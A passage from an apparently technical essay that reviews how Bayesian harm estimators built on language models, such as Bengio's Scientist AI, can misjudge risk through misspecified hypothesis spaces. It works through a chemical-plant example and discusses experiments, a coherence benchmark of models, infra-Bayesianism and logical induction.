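They describe the result as close to the posterior, but nothing limits how far off it can be when two theories fit the data equally well. For example, the leveling-off and runaway versions of the plant's reaction predict the same thing about every batch so far, so every rewrite from one to the other is accepted. If the language model turns the runaway version into the leveling-off version 50 percent of the time and does the reverse 5 percent of the time, a particle spends one eleventh of its time on the runaway version. The average risk of the full dose is then 5.5 percent, and the estimator rejects it. If the reverse rewrite happens 3 percent of the time, the risk is 3.8 percent and the estimator approves the dose. The full formula would correct for these rewriting habits, so the decision would depend on the prior instead.

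Checking a rewrite on ten examples also lets some bad rewrites through. Zhang and colleagues write that a particle never degrades after it has found a strong rule, but a rewrite that is wrong on one input in ten has a 35 percent chance of making no mistakes in a batch. Because the method also occasionally accepts a rule that does worse on the batch, such a rewrite replaces a perfect rule about 37 percent of the time.

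The other version weights the rules instead of using an accept–reject step. Each weight is the rule's likelihood on the latest 40 examples, raised to the power 1/β, where β falls from 10 to 1 during training. A rule that makes two more mistakes than another gets more than half the other's weight at the start of training, but only 1/361 of it at the end. If most of the weight falls on a few rules, the program replaces the weakest rules with copies of those. The language model then rewrites every rule, changing the better half cautiously and the worse half more freely. Zhang and colleagues call this scheme pragmatic because it skips the bookkeeping that a formal sampler needs.

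Neither version calculates a prior. The language model acts as an implicit prior, since a theory it seldom writes will seldom be among the ten. The estimated risk can therefore be too high or too low. Adding "painting the door bursts the tank" to the leading explanation would lower its prior probability by a factor of 2²⁶⁴ under a length prior, but here it would carry no penalty. If one of ten equally good particles included that clause, the estimator would put the risk of painting the door at about 11 percent and forbid it. The estimator can also miss a real risk. A theory that assigns an action a 50 percent risk needs only 8.2 percent of the posterior to push the average risk past the plant's 5 percent limit, and even ten perfect draws would miss a theory with that share 42 percent of the time.

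The experiments use Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, with 100 training examples, 20 rewriting steps and three repeats with different random choices. The table gives averages for five of the seven tasks. The first two rows show squared errors, where lower is better, and the others show accuracies.

| Task | One run | Five runs combined | Best of five runs | Ten rules, accept–reject | Ten rules, reweighting |
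|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 8.68 | 4.54 | 5.87 | 1.00 | 2.43 |
| Quadratic curve | 74.77 | 28.31 | 4.44 | 9.02 | 3.10 |
| Two circles | 97.5% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Does the sequence contain a zero? | 78.3% | 91.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Is the sum of four digits even? | 87.2% | 67.2% | 100% | 90.6% | 100% |

The last row, which Zhang and colleagues call sum parity, separates the two kinds of failure especially clearly. Four of the fifteen single runs behind the "five runs" columns ended with the right rule, at least one in each of the three repeats, so the true theory was always on the list. The vote of five still averaged only 67.2 percent, because it gave every theory the same weight and the wrong rules outvoted the right one.

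Scoring the five finished rules once on the 100 training examples would probably have fixed this, because the right rule fits all of them and a rule that gets half of them wrong has a likelihood about 10⁶⁴ times lower. The full method took about three times as long as the five runs, so on this task much of its advantage could have been had in less time.

The evidence that the accept–reject step matters is weaker than Zhang and colleagues suggest. Accuracy on sum parity fell from 97.2 to 75.0 percent when they removed the step. But the full method, with the same ten rules, scored 90.6 percent in their main comparison and 75.6 percent in a test of different pool sizes. The drop is about as large as the variation between their own measurements of the full method, each based on three repeats.

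In the two-circles task, the prompt included the sentence "The decision boundary is a circle". A person had therefore supplied the form of the theory, and the system only had to estimate a radius, so its perfect score isn't evidence that it can find the right kind of theory.

For sum parity, the system did have to find the rule, and Llama found it in about a quarter of single runs. If ten independent attempts each have a 4 in 15 chance of success, all ten fail 4.5 percent of the time. Newer models would probably find such a rule on nearly every attempt. But if a model writes a theory only once in a thousand attempts, ten attempts all miss it 99 percent of the time, and reweighting can't help because the theory isn't among the candidates.

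Zhang and colleagues suggest using disagreement among the ten rules as a sign of uncertainty. On sum parity, all ten agreed on every test case after reweighting, and the pool contained between four and nine wordings of one rule. The agreement was justified there because the rule was right. But ten wordings of the sticking-valve theory would agree just as completely that the full dose is safe.

### What the model's habits do to the weights

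Language models generate some descriptions more readily than others, and the systems differ in how much this affects their results. Ellis removes duplicates and gives each description its own prior, so the model's tendencies determine which descriptions are considered but have little effect on their relative weights. In the Verbalized Particle Posterior, they also affect the weights, because a theory that the model can phrase in five ways may take up five of the ten places on the list.

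An explicit prior over sentences is also hard to choose. Ellis first used the probability a small language model assigns to the description's text. This worked fairly well for numbers but badly for the logical concepts, where the same idea can be phrased in many ways and the model's probabilities depended on the phrasing. Ellis then trained a prior on people's judgments, which fitted much better. A harm estimator with such a prior would reflect people's sense of what is plausible, along with their blind spots.

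Piriyakulkij and colleagues make a theory's prior inversely proportional to its number of words, so adding the six-word clause about the door to a six-word theory would only halve its prior. This prior can't be used over all sentences, because the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length and their priors would add up to infinity. It makes sense only for a finite list, so the real hypothesis space is the list that the language model has written.

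### Adding laws when nothing on the list fits

Statisticians call a problem M-open if the true model may lie outside the current set of candidates. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) presents a system for this case that starts with a list of candidate models, fits their constants numerically, and weights them by how well they explain the data. It then runs the experiment for which their predictions differ most. When the best model predicts poorly, the system shows the data to a language model and asks for new candidates. The language model is used only for this step, and conventional code calculates all the weights and forecasts.

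The chemistry test has 57 simulated worlds, each with a hidden law for the speed of a reaction. The speed depends on seven variables the system can control, including temperature, acidity and the concentrations of several substances. Nine worlds follow standard textbook laws, and the other 48 follow compound ones. The system begins with the nine textbook laws, up to twelve more that GPT-5.6 Luna writes, and three measurements. It then chooses 22 more measurements. A run passes if its forecast error on new conditions is below a fixed limit.

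To see what the language model contributed, Murphy also ran the system with the nine textbook laws alone. After 15 measurements, both versions passed every run in the nine worlds whose law was on the starting list. In the other 48 worlds, the language model raised the pass rate by 39.6 percentage points (95 percent interval 27.8 to 51.4). This is direct evidence that a language model can repair a hypothesis space that lacks the true law. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the laws the model wrote at the start from the effect of those it added later.

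After 25 measurements, the full system passed 134 of its 171 runs (78.4 percent). Murphy compares it with LLM-AutoSciLab, a 2026 system by Sanchit Kabra and colleagues that pairs a language model with an evolutionary search over formulas. LLM-AutoSciLab passed 15.8 percent. Part of that gap may come from the test conditions, since Kabra and colleagues had used more measurements, and a formula that breaks down anywhere in the test range counts as a failure.

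A system can pass without recovering the true law. Murphy deliberately scores forecasts, because different mechanisms can behave almost identically. In one of the compound worlds, the system passed even though its best law was the true one multiplied by three superfluous factors. In another, it failed after settling on a law that levels off at high concentrations, when the true rate was proportional to a power of one concentration.

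The pass rates don't show whether the 37 failed runs lacked the true law or gave it too little weight. In the world that follows a power law, the true law was more likely missing. It has one constant fewer than the law that won, so the scoring would have favored it unless its fit was clearly worse. If it was missing, either the language model hadn't written it or the system had removed it earlier, as it does with low-scoring laws.

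LLM-AutoSciLab is a clear example of the other failure. Its error rose sharply with ten measurements, and Murphy traced this to the step that chooses the final formula. That step compared some candidates by their fit to the training data and others by their fit to separate validation data, so it picked formulas that overfit the training data. When Murphy changed the code to judge all candidates on the same validation data, the error fell about ninefold, because the candidates already included much better formulas.

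### High confidence in an incomplete list

Murphy's system reserves no probability for laws that nobody has proposed, so a single law can dominate the list before the right one appears. The system cuts its list only when one law holds more than 90 percent of the weight and has a typical error of at most 5 percent. In one chemistry run, it cut the list from 14 laws to 6 after the eighth measurement. At the fifteenth measurement, the fit was no longer good enough, so the language model wrote more laws. One of the new laws became dominant and sharply reduced the error.

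In a test on simulated diabetes patients, the true model can never be among Murphy's candidates, because the simulator tracks 13 hidden quantities for each patient and a candidate may have at most six. For one patient, a single candidate held 99.81 percent of the weight after six training episodes. The system's glucose forecasts were still better than those of every other method Murphy tried, so the false model was useful for the kinds of meals and insulin doses in the test.

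One could reserve some probability for theories that nobody has written. At the plant, reserving 8.2 percent and assigning it a 50 percent risk of harm would be enough to block the full dose. It would also block every other action, because a theory with no content can't single out the additives.

Murphy's system instead searches for new theories when it detects a surprise, which it measures by the median error over past experiments. The median keeps a few odd measurements from triggering a search, but Murphy notes that it can also delay the search after a single informative failure. If the plant's tank burst once in ten thousand batches, the median error would hardly change and the system wouldn't search for new theories.

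The scoring can also turn against a theory that is already on the list. In the chemistry test, Murphy uses the Bayesian information criterion, a shortcut that divides a law's weight by √N for each constant it fits, where N is the number of measurements. This assumes that the measurements say something about each constant. Suppose the runaway version of the plant's reaction has one extra constant, for how strongly heat speeds up the reaction, and that the two versions start with equal priors. Batches with traces of the additives carry no information about this constant, so exact Bayesian arithmetic would leave the two versions at 50 percent each forever. The shortcut lowers the runaway version's share with every batch. After 127 batches, or about thirteen days, the estimated risk falls below 5 percent and the estimator approves the dose, although it has learned nothing about large amounts.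 (Murphy acknowledges that the criterion's assumptions fail for constants that the data don't determine. With at most 25 measurements in the chemistry test, the penalty there is at most fivefold.)

A more exact method averages a law's fit over a range of values for each constant, but the language model may choose that range after it has seen the data. Murphy warns that a narrow range around the best fit inflates the score. For example, if 80 percent of a year's batches ran warm, a theory that allows any rate between 70 and 90 percent scores five times as high as one that allows any rate from 0 to 100 percent.

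### Asking for theories of harm

These systems prompt their language models for theories that explain the data better. Like any search guided by fit, this would not turn up the runaway theory. An operator could instead prompt the model for what could make the full dose dangerous, an approach similar to Bengio's harm-directed sampling. A model trained on chemistry would probably mention a runaway reaction, which would add that theory to the list of candidates.

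Its weight would then depend only on the scoring. Suppose the leveling-off version takes twelve words, the runaway version takes six more (264 bits), and the plant has run for ten years.

| How the system weights the two versions | Weight of the runaway version | Estimated risk of the full dose |
|---|---|---|
| Inversely to the number of words | 40% | 20.6% |
| By particles, with one of ten carrying it | 10% | 5.9% |
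| By the information criterion, with one extra constant | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| By a length prior | about 10⁻⁸⁰ | 1.0% |

Two of these estimators lead to rejecting the dose and two to approving it, though all of them include the true theory and use the same record. Testing the full concentrations in a flask would bring their estimates closer together. The methods of Murphy and of Piriyakulkij and colleagues could now find this test, even if the runaway version has only half a percent of the weight, because it is the only experiment for which the two versions predict different results.

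## What a sentence predicts and what it leaves open

The systems in the previous section score sentences. Anyone can get probabilities from a program by running it, but a sentence first needs an interpreter, which here means anything that turns the words into a probability for each possible observation. Two interpreters can turn the same words into different theories.

Suppose the supplier's data sheet for the first additive contains the sentence "the additive is safe at normal temperatures", and the plant runs its batches at 60 °C. One interpreter takes "normal temperatures" to mean room temperature. The sentence then implies nothing about a batch at 60 °C, so the interpreter assigns an even chance that the batch runs warm. A second interpreter takes the phrase to mean the temperatures at which the plant normally works. The additive then causes no heating at 60 °C, and a batch runs warm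 only one time in ten. Three warm batches in a row have probability 0.125 under the first interpreter and 0.001 under the second, a ratio of 125.

Suppose the supplier meant room temperature and the sentence is true. With the second interpreter, the estimator would wrongly count the warm batches as strong evidence against the sentence. Before those batches, it would have made a more dangerous mistake by expecting, based on the data sheet, only the ordinary 1 percent risk from a large dose at 60 °C.

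This is misspecification again, but checking which sentences are on the list won't reveal it. Bayes' rule scores each sentence together with its interpreter. If the estimator has only one interpreter, its real hypothesis space is the set of distributions that interpreter produces from the sentences. That set can lack the true distribution even when a true sentence is on the list. More batches won't correct the reading, because they only move weight among sentences read by the same interpreter. A sentence with explicit figures, such as "the additive is safe below 25 °C", leaves less room for error, but it helps only if someone has put it on the list.

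An estimator could instead treat the reading as one more unknown. If it starts with half its weight on each reading, three warm batches raise the weight on the room-temperature reading to 99.2 percent. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* suggests representing the ambiguity of safety rules written in words with a probability distribution over formal interpretations, but lists how to do this as an open problem. The right reading must also start with some weight, so the realizability assumption applies to readings as well as theories.

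### Interpreters in use

In the number game, Ellis used translation into code. A language model turns each description into a Python program, always taking the most probable next word, so every description gets exactly one program. The probability of an example x under a concept C is

$$P(x\mid C) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[x\in C]}{|C|} + \frac{\varepsilon}{100}$$

where |C| is how many numbers from 1 to 100 fit the program and ε is a small chance that the example comes from anywhere in that range.

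Suppose ε is 0.01 and the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. With a correct translation, "powers of two" is about 4,700 times as probable as "even numbers". If the translation mistakenly stops at 32, "powers of two" is only about 5 times as probable, even though the sentence itself is still right.

A sentence translated into a program gives the same answer every time, and anyone can inspect the program. But translation makes vague words precise, so "numbers around 20" becomes one fixed range. Ellis mentions a neural network as an alternative that would allow fuzzier comparisons. The English sentences are still useful. Ellis's system matched people's judgments much less well when it wrote its hypotheses directly in Python, without English descriptions.

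The Verbalized Particle Posterior uses a language model as the interpreter, which works even for rules that nobody knows how to code. But the model's other knowledge also affects the forecasts. If an operator gives the model the sentence "the additives react when mixed" and asks about the full dose, the answer will depend on what the model has learned about reactions in general. That may well improve the forecast, but the weight then measures the sentence and the model together, so a different model could rank the same list differently.

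In the 2026 Scientist AI design of Bengio and colleagues, the same network interprets a sentence and judges whether it is true, with no separate translation step. Each valid statement, meaning one that is either true or false, has a variable that equals 1 if the statement is true. "Hello!" is not a valid statement, but "Yoshua uttered Hello!" is. When the Explainer proposes a statement, the Predictor estimates what would follow if it were true. The meaning of "the additive is safe at normal temperatures" is therefore its effect on the Predictor's other probabilities, such as the probability of a warm batch at 60 °C.

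### Semantic coverage

The Predictor has to interpret its queries as people intend them, a property Bengio and colleagues call semantic coverage. A Predictor has semantic coverage for a family of queries if it "does not confidently exclude the intended reading" unless the data logically warrant doing so. Any remaining ambiguity has to appear as uncertainty in its answers. They assume (Assumption 4.11) that, with enough suitably labeled data and computation, the trained Predictor has semantic coverage for the kinds of statement that matter.

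The first argument for the assumption is that current language models clearly handle meaning well, and a Predictor close to its target would lose none of this ability. Bengio and colleagues argue that it would lose none because one can recover next-word prediction from it. For any opening of a text and any possible next word, one can write a statement that is true if the text continues with that word. The Predictor's probabilities for these statements give a next-word prediction.

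Bengio and colleagues accept that competence with language doesn't guarantee that a hidden variable has its intended meaning. To encourage the intended meaning, they rely on what they call semantic anchoring, in which the same words express both a possible fact and the content of people's claims about it. The variable for "the additive is safe at normal temperatures" therefore has to fit data sheets, paraphrases, translations, accident reports and measurements. A wrong meaning would fit some of these and conflict with others. The Explainer must also consider whether each asserted claim is true, which helps keep "X is true" from coming to mean "people claim X". Bengio and colleagues expect the meanings to carry over to sentences that the Predictor has never encountered, because sentences consist of reusable parts.

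This argument is reasonable for words that a lot of varied evidence constrains, but it is weaker for the plant's data sheet. Most users never heat the additive to 60 °C, so most documents about it would fit either reading of "normal temperatures". If two readings fit every record, anchoring can favor only the shorter one, just as the estimator could use only length to choose between the leveling-off and runaway versions of the reaction.

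Coverage is also a weak requirement for a harm estimator. Suppose the Predictor gives 6 percent to the intended reading, under which the full dose has a 50 percent risk, and 94 percent to a reading with the ordinary 1 percent risk. The average risk is 3.9 percent and the plant approves the dose, even though the Predictor hasn't confidently excluded the intended reading.

Bengio and colleagues present all this as an assumption and recommend testing it. Testers could check whether the Predictor's answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, respect contradictions and entailments, and change correctly when a claim appears as a fact instead of as someone's assertion. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to be uncertain or abstain when the evidence for a meaning is thin. Their conclusion that the Predictor is accurate, meaning close to the Bayesian posterior, depends on the assumption.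 They concede that the posterior can be wrong under misspecification, so a Predictor could be accurate in this sense and still put the risk of the full dose at 1 percent.

### A test of coherence

A system that averages over hidden statements needs its probabilities to agree with one another. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether those of current language models do. The test checks a basic rule of probability. A forecast of an event must equal the average of the forecasts for each possible hidden state, weighted by how probable each state is:

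$$P(Y) = \sum_h P(h)\,P(Y\mid h)$$

where Y is the event and h stands for a hidden state. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile factory will close, and each source is either careful or careless. From the track records, one newspaper has a 25.8 percent chance of being careful. The chance of closure is 11.4 percent if it is careful and 37.4 percent if it isn't, so the overall chance must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7 percent. Potash asked each model for all five numbers in separate calls, so that it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another, and then compared its direct answer with the average that its other four answers imply.

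Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The gaps are in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near a probability of 50 percent. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate gaps that persist from gaps that depend on the wording.

| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap | Mean error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
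| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (not clearly above zero) | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (not clearly above zero) | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The mean gaps of 0.08 and 0.12 for the best two models amount to less than two percentage points. DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku have persistent gaps of 0.27 to 0.35, which differ in size and direction from question to question, so no fixed correction removes them. Near the plant's 5 percent limit, a gap of 0.3 is the difference between 4.2 and 5.6 percent. An estimator could approve a dose by one route and refuse it by the other. (Potash used only questions with true answers between 10 and 90 percent, so the gaps could be larger or smaller at such low risks.)

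Some items in the test state every probability, while others use words such as "usually" and leave the models to supply the numbers. Averaged over the seven models, the error in P(Y|h) was 0.07 when the items stated the numbers and 0.63 when they didn't. An error of 0.63 is roughly the difference between 50 and 65 percent. Potash points out that this error partly reflects how a model turns "usually" into a number, since the true values come from figures the models never saw. A harm estimator that reads theories in ordinary prose would make the same kind of error.

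None of the seven models was trained with the Scientist AI objective, which penalizes such inconsistencies. The results therefore describe the models that engineers might adapt into a near-term filter and are only weak evidence about a finished Predictor.

An estimator can also be coherent without having the right theory. Gemini and GLM have the same mean gap, but Gemini's error is almost twice as large. The plant's two-theory estimator is perfectly coherent, because its answer is defined as the average over its theories, yet its log-odds for a burst are about 3.3 below those of the three-theory estimator. A large gap is still a useful warning, since within each model, answers with gaps above 0.5 had two to five times the error of answers with gaps of 0.1 or less.

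The results also give little reason to expect that averaging over hidden states will by itself make a forecast more accurate. The average was closer to the truth than the direct answer on only 39 to 49 percent of the questions, depending on the model.

### Theories of part of the world

Interpreters go wrong partly because they have to fill in whatever a sentence leaves open, but leaving things open is also the main advantage of sentences. "The two additives react when mixed" can be true whatever happens to the pressure readings or the staff rota. A program in the universal mixture covers the whole record, so one wrong detail makes it false. An agent inside its world is smaller than that world and can't store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it, as Demski and Garrabrant note, but it could store many true sentences about it.

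Bayes' rule can't directly use a sentence that predicts only some of the data, because it needs the probability that each theory gives to all the data. One can add a background model that covers the rest. If two sentences share the same background and differ only about warm batches, the background's contribution cancels from the ratio of their posteriors, so errors in it don't affect the comparison. But partial theories can be true together. The additives may react and the valve may also stick, yet the probabilities of the plant's three theories add up to 100 percent, as if only one could be true.

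The Scientist AI design avoids this second difficulty by giving each statement its own probability, so several can be likely at once. But those probabilities come from a posterior over causal models that each cover every variable, and the realizability requirement applies to these complete models. Even if an operator asks about only one small part of the world, the guarantee that the posterior can find the right answer still assumes that one of the models is right about all of it.

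*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* lists partial theories among its open problems. A theory that explains all the evidence will generally be too large for the calculations and searches that the paper's harm bounds require. The open problem is to find bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong before they take a risk. Such bounds might remove the need to give positive prior weight to a single model that is right about everything.

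The paper's proof can't easily handle a theory stated as a sentence. It averages over data that the true theory generates to show that the theory's posterior is unlikely to fall far. A sentence about warm batches doesn't generate data, because it leaves most of the record open. A replacement proof needs a rule for whatever the sentence doesn't cover, and two lines of research offer different rules.

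### Infra-Bayesianism

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, proposes a theory of learning meant to work even if the truth is outside the hypothesis space. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The learner assigns no probabilities within the set, and it judges each action by the distribution in the set under which that action does worst. Economists call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian, after Frank Knight.

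A sentence translates naturally into a set of probability distributions. "A full dose goes well at least 30 percent of the time" becomes the set of all distributions with a success rate of at least 30 percent. The sentence is true if the actual rate is 50 percent, and it stays true if the rate changes from day to day without falling below 30 percent.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove what a learner can achieve with hypotheses that leave some things open. In each round the learner picks an action, and a model gives a set of probability distributions over what may happen after that action. Nature can choose a different distribution from the set each time, and its choice can depend on the learner's past actions. A model is true if nature always chooses from its sets, so several models can be true at once. One of their examples is a household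 robot that can describe its own movements fairly well with fixed probabilities but can describe the people around it only with a set of distributions.

The worst-case value of an action, and the learner's regret after T rounds, are

$$f^M(a) = \min_{\mu\in M(a)} \mathbf{E}_\mu[r], \qquad \text{regret} = T\max_a f^M(a) - \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big],$$

where r is the reward, between 0 and 1, and the regret is for the least favorable environment that the model allows. Low regret against every model in the class means that the learner earns, on average, about as much as the most favorable true model guarantees, or more.

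Suppose a full-dose batch is worth 1 if it goes well and 0 if the tank bursts, and an ordinary batch is always worth 0.6. The sentence with the 30 percent floor guarantees an expected value of only 0.3 from dosing, so the learner should run ordinary batches. If a sentence with a 90 percent floor were true, it would guarantee 0.9. The sentence "a full dose may turn out any way" is true in every world but guarantees nothing from dosing. The learner still needs true sentences, but they can say much less than a complete theory, and those that rule out more can guarantee more.

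Appel and Kosoy prove that in two special cases regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. Over 10,000 batches the square root is 100, so the average shortfall per batch is at most about 0.01 times a constant that depends on the models. A burst tank can add at most one unit of regret, so the bound does not rule out a learner that tries the full dose as an experiment.

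Another drawback is the computation required. Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm for one of the two cases is not computationally efficient. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves a bound of the same form for a simpler setting, but it also leaves open when a low-regret method can run efficiently.

### An infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first agent that learns in this way. It has to update a set of distributions without undermining its own plans. If it only applied Bayes' rule to each distribution, an observation could change which one is the worst case, and the agent might abandon a plan it had been right to choose.

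The agent gives each distribution a weight and an offset, which records value from possibilities that the data have since ruled out. Suppose a distribution with weight 1 gave a flask test a 40 percent chance of failing, and the plan would have earned 0.5 in that case. After the flask passes, the distribution keeps a weight of 0.6 and its offset grows by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, before a final rescaling. If every set contains only one distribution, the method reduces to Bayes' rule.

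The most informative experiment has two levers. The first pays out 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent. In a risky world, the first lever also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000, while in a safe world it does not. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to this and plans for the worse of the two worlds, though it learns the payout rates in the ordinary Bayesian way. The table shows results for the Bayesian agents that always choose the lever with the higher expected reward.

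| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matches a Bayesian agent with the right prior in risky worlds and does far better than one with the wrong prior. In safe worlds, its caution leads to more regret. Choosing the worse lever there loses 0.4 on average, so the agent's median regret of 39.6 corresponds to about 99 such choices, compared with one for the Bayesian agent.

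In another test, the payout rates of two levers could change at any step within known ranges. Aryal and colleagues say their agent would stick to the lever with the better worst case even if the other kept paying more. That makes sense against an opponent who sets a trap, but it wastes money if there is no opponent. So far, they have built only agents that have small hypothesis spaces and make decisions that don't affect later ones.

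The experiment gives the wrong prior to a Bayesian agent that has the risky world among its hypotheses. It doesn't test an agent that lacks that hypothesis. If the plant's estimator took the worst case over its no-fault and sticking-valve theories, it would still get a risk of 1 percent, because both theories give that figure. It could avoid this by using sentences that leave the result of a full dose open, since the worst case would then be a burst tank.

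The same rule would forbid painting the door until a sentence on the list rules out harm from painting. A worst-case estimator is much safer than an averaging one, which relies on someone thinking of the hazard. But the worst-case estimator needs someone to establish that each harmless action is harmless, and at a working plant that could require a very long list.

### Logical induction

Logical induction, by contrast, does not require the predictor to have a list of theories that includes the truth. It was designed for uncertainty about mathematics, such as how confident to be in an unproved conjecture. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each day the market sets a price between 0 and 1 for every logical sentence, and a contract on a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. A separate process keeps proving more sentences.

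A trader is a strategy for buying and selling these contracts. It exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The market is a logical inductor if no trader computable in polynomial time exploits it. The paper proves that a computable logical inductor exists for every such proof process.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives an intuitive argument for why this leads to good predictions. If some efficient method could find a pattern that the prices don't reflect, a trader could use the method to make money indefinitely, so the prices must eventually reflect the pattern.

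The idea carries over to the plant if we treat each batch report as a sentence that the market settles when the batch ends. Suppose a trader buys "the next batch runs warm" whenever both additives are present and the price is below 0.70. If 80 percent of those batches run warm, the trader gains at least 0.10 per contract on average, so the price can't stay that low indefinitely in a market that such traders can't exploit. The trader's strategy contains a partial theory that covers only batches with both additives, and it makes no other trades. The designer doesn't have to list this theory, because the market must resist exploitation by every efficient trader.

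This aim is weaker than containing every computable theory, so a program can achieve it. Putnam's construction still produces a computable sequence that contradicts the market's forecasts at every step. The definition allows this as long as no efficient trader can profit from it without limit.

The logical induction theorem doesn't guarantee good estimates by any particular date. One could replace the prices on the first billion days with nonsense and still have a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a finite amount in a finite time. This guarantee is much weaker than the universal mixture's bound, which caps the total excess loss by the length of the true program.

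The market also learns through contracts that pay out. A contract on "a full dose bursts the tank" can't pay out until someone gives the tank a full dose, or until the result follows from sentences already proved. A trader with the right theory could buy the contract at 0.01, but would have no winnings to push the price up with. So the price could still be 0.01 when the plant's controller proposes the dose.
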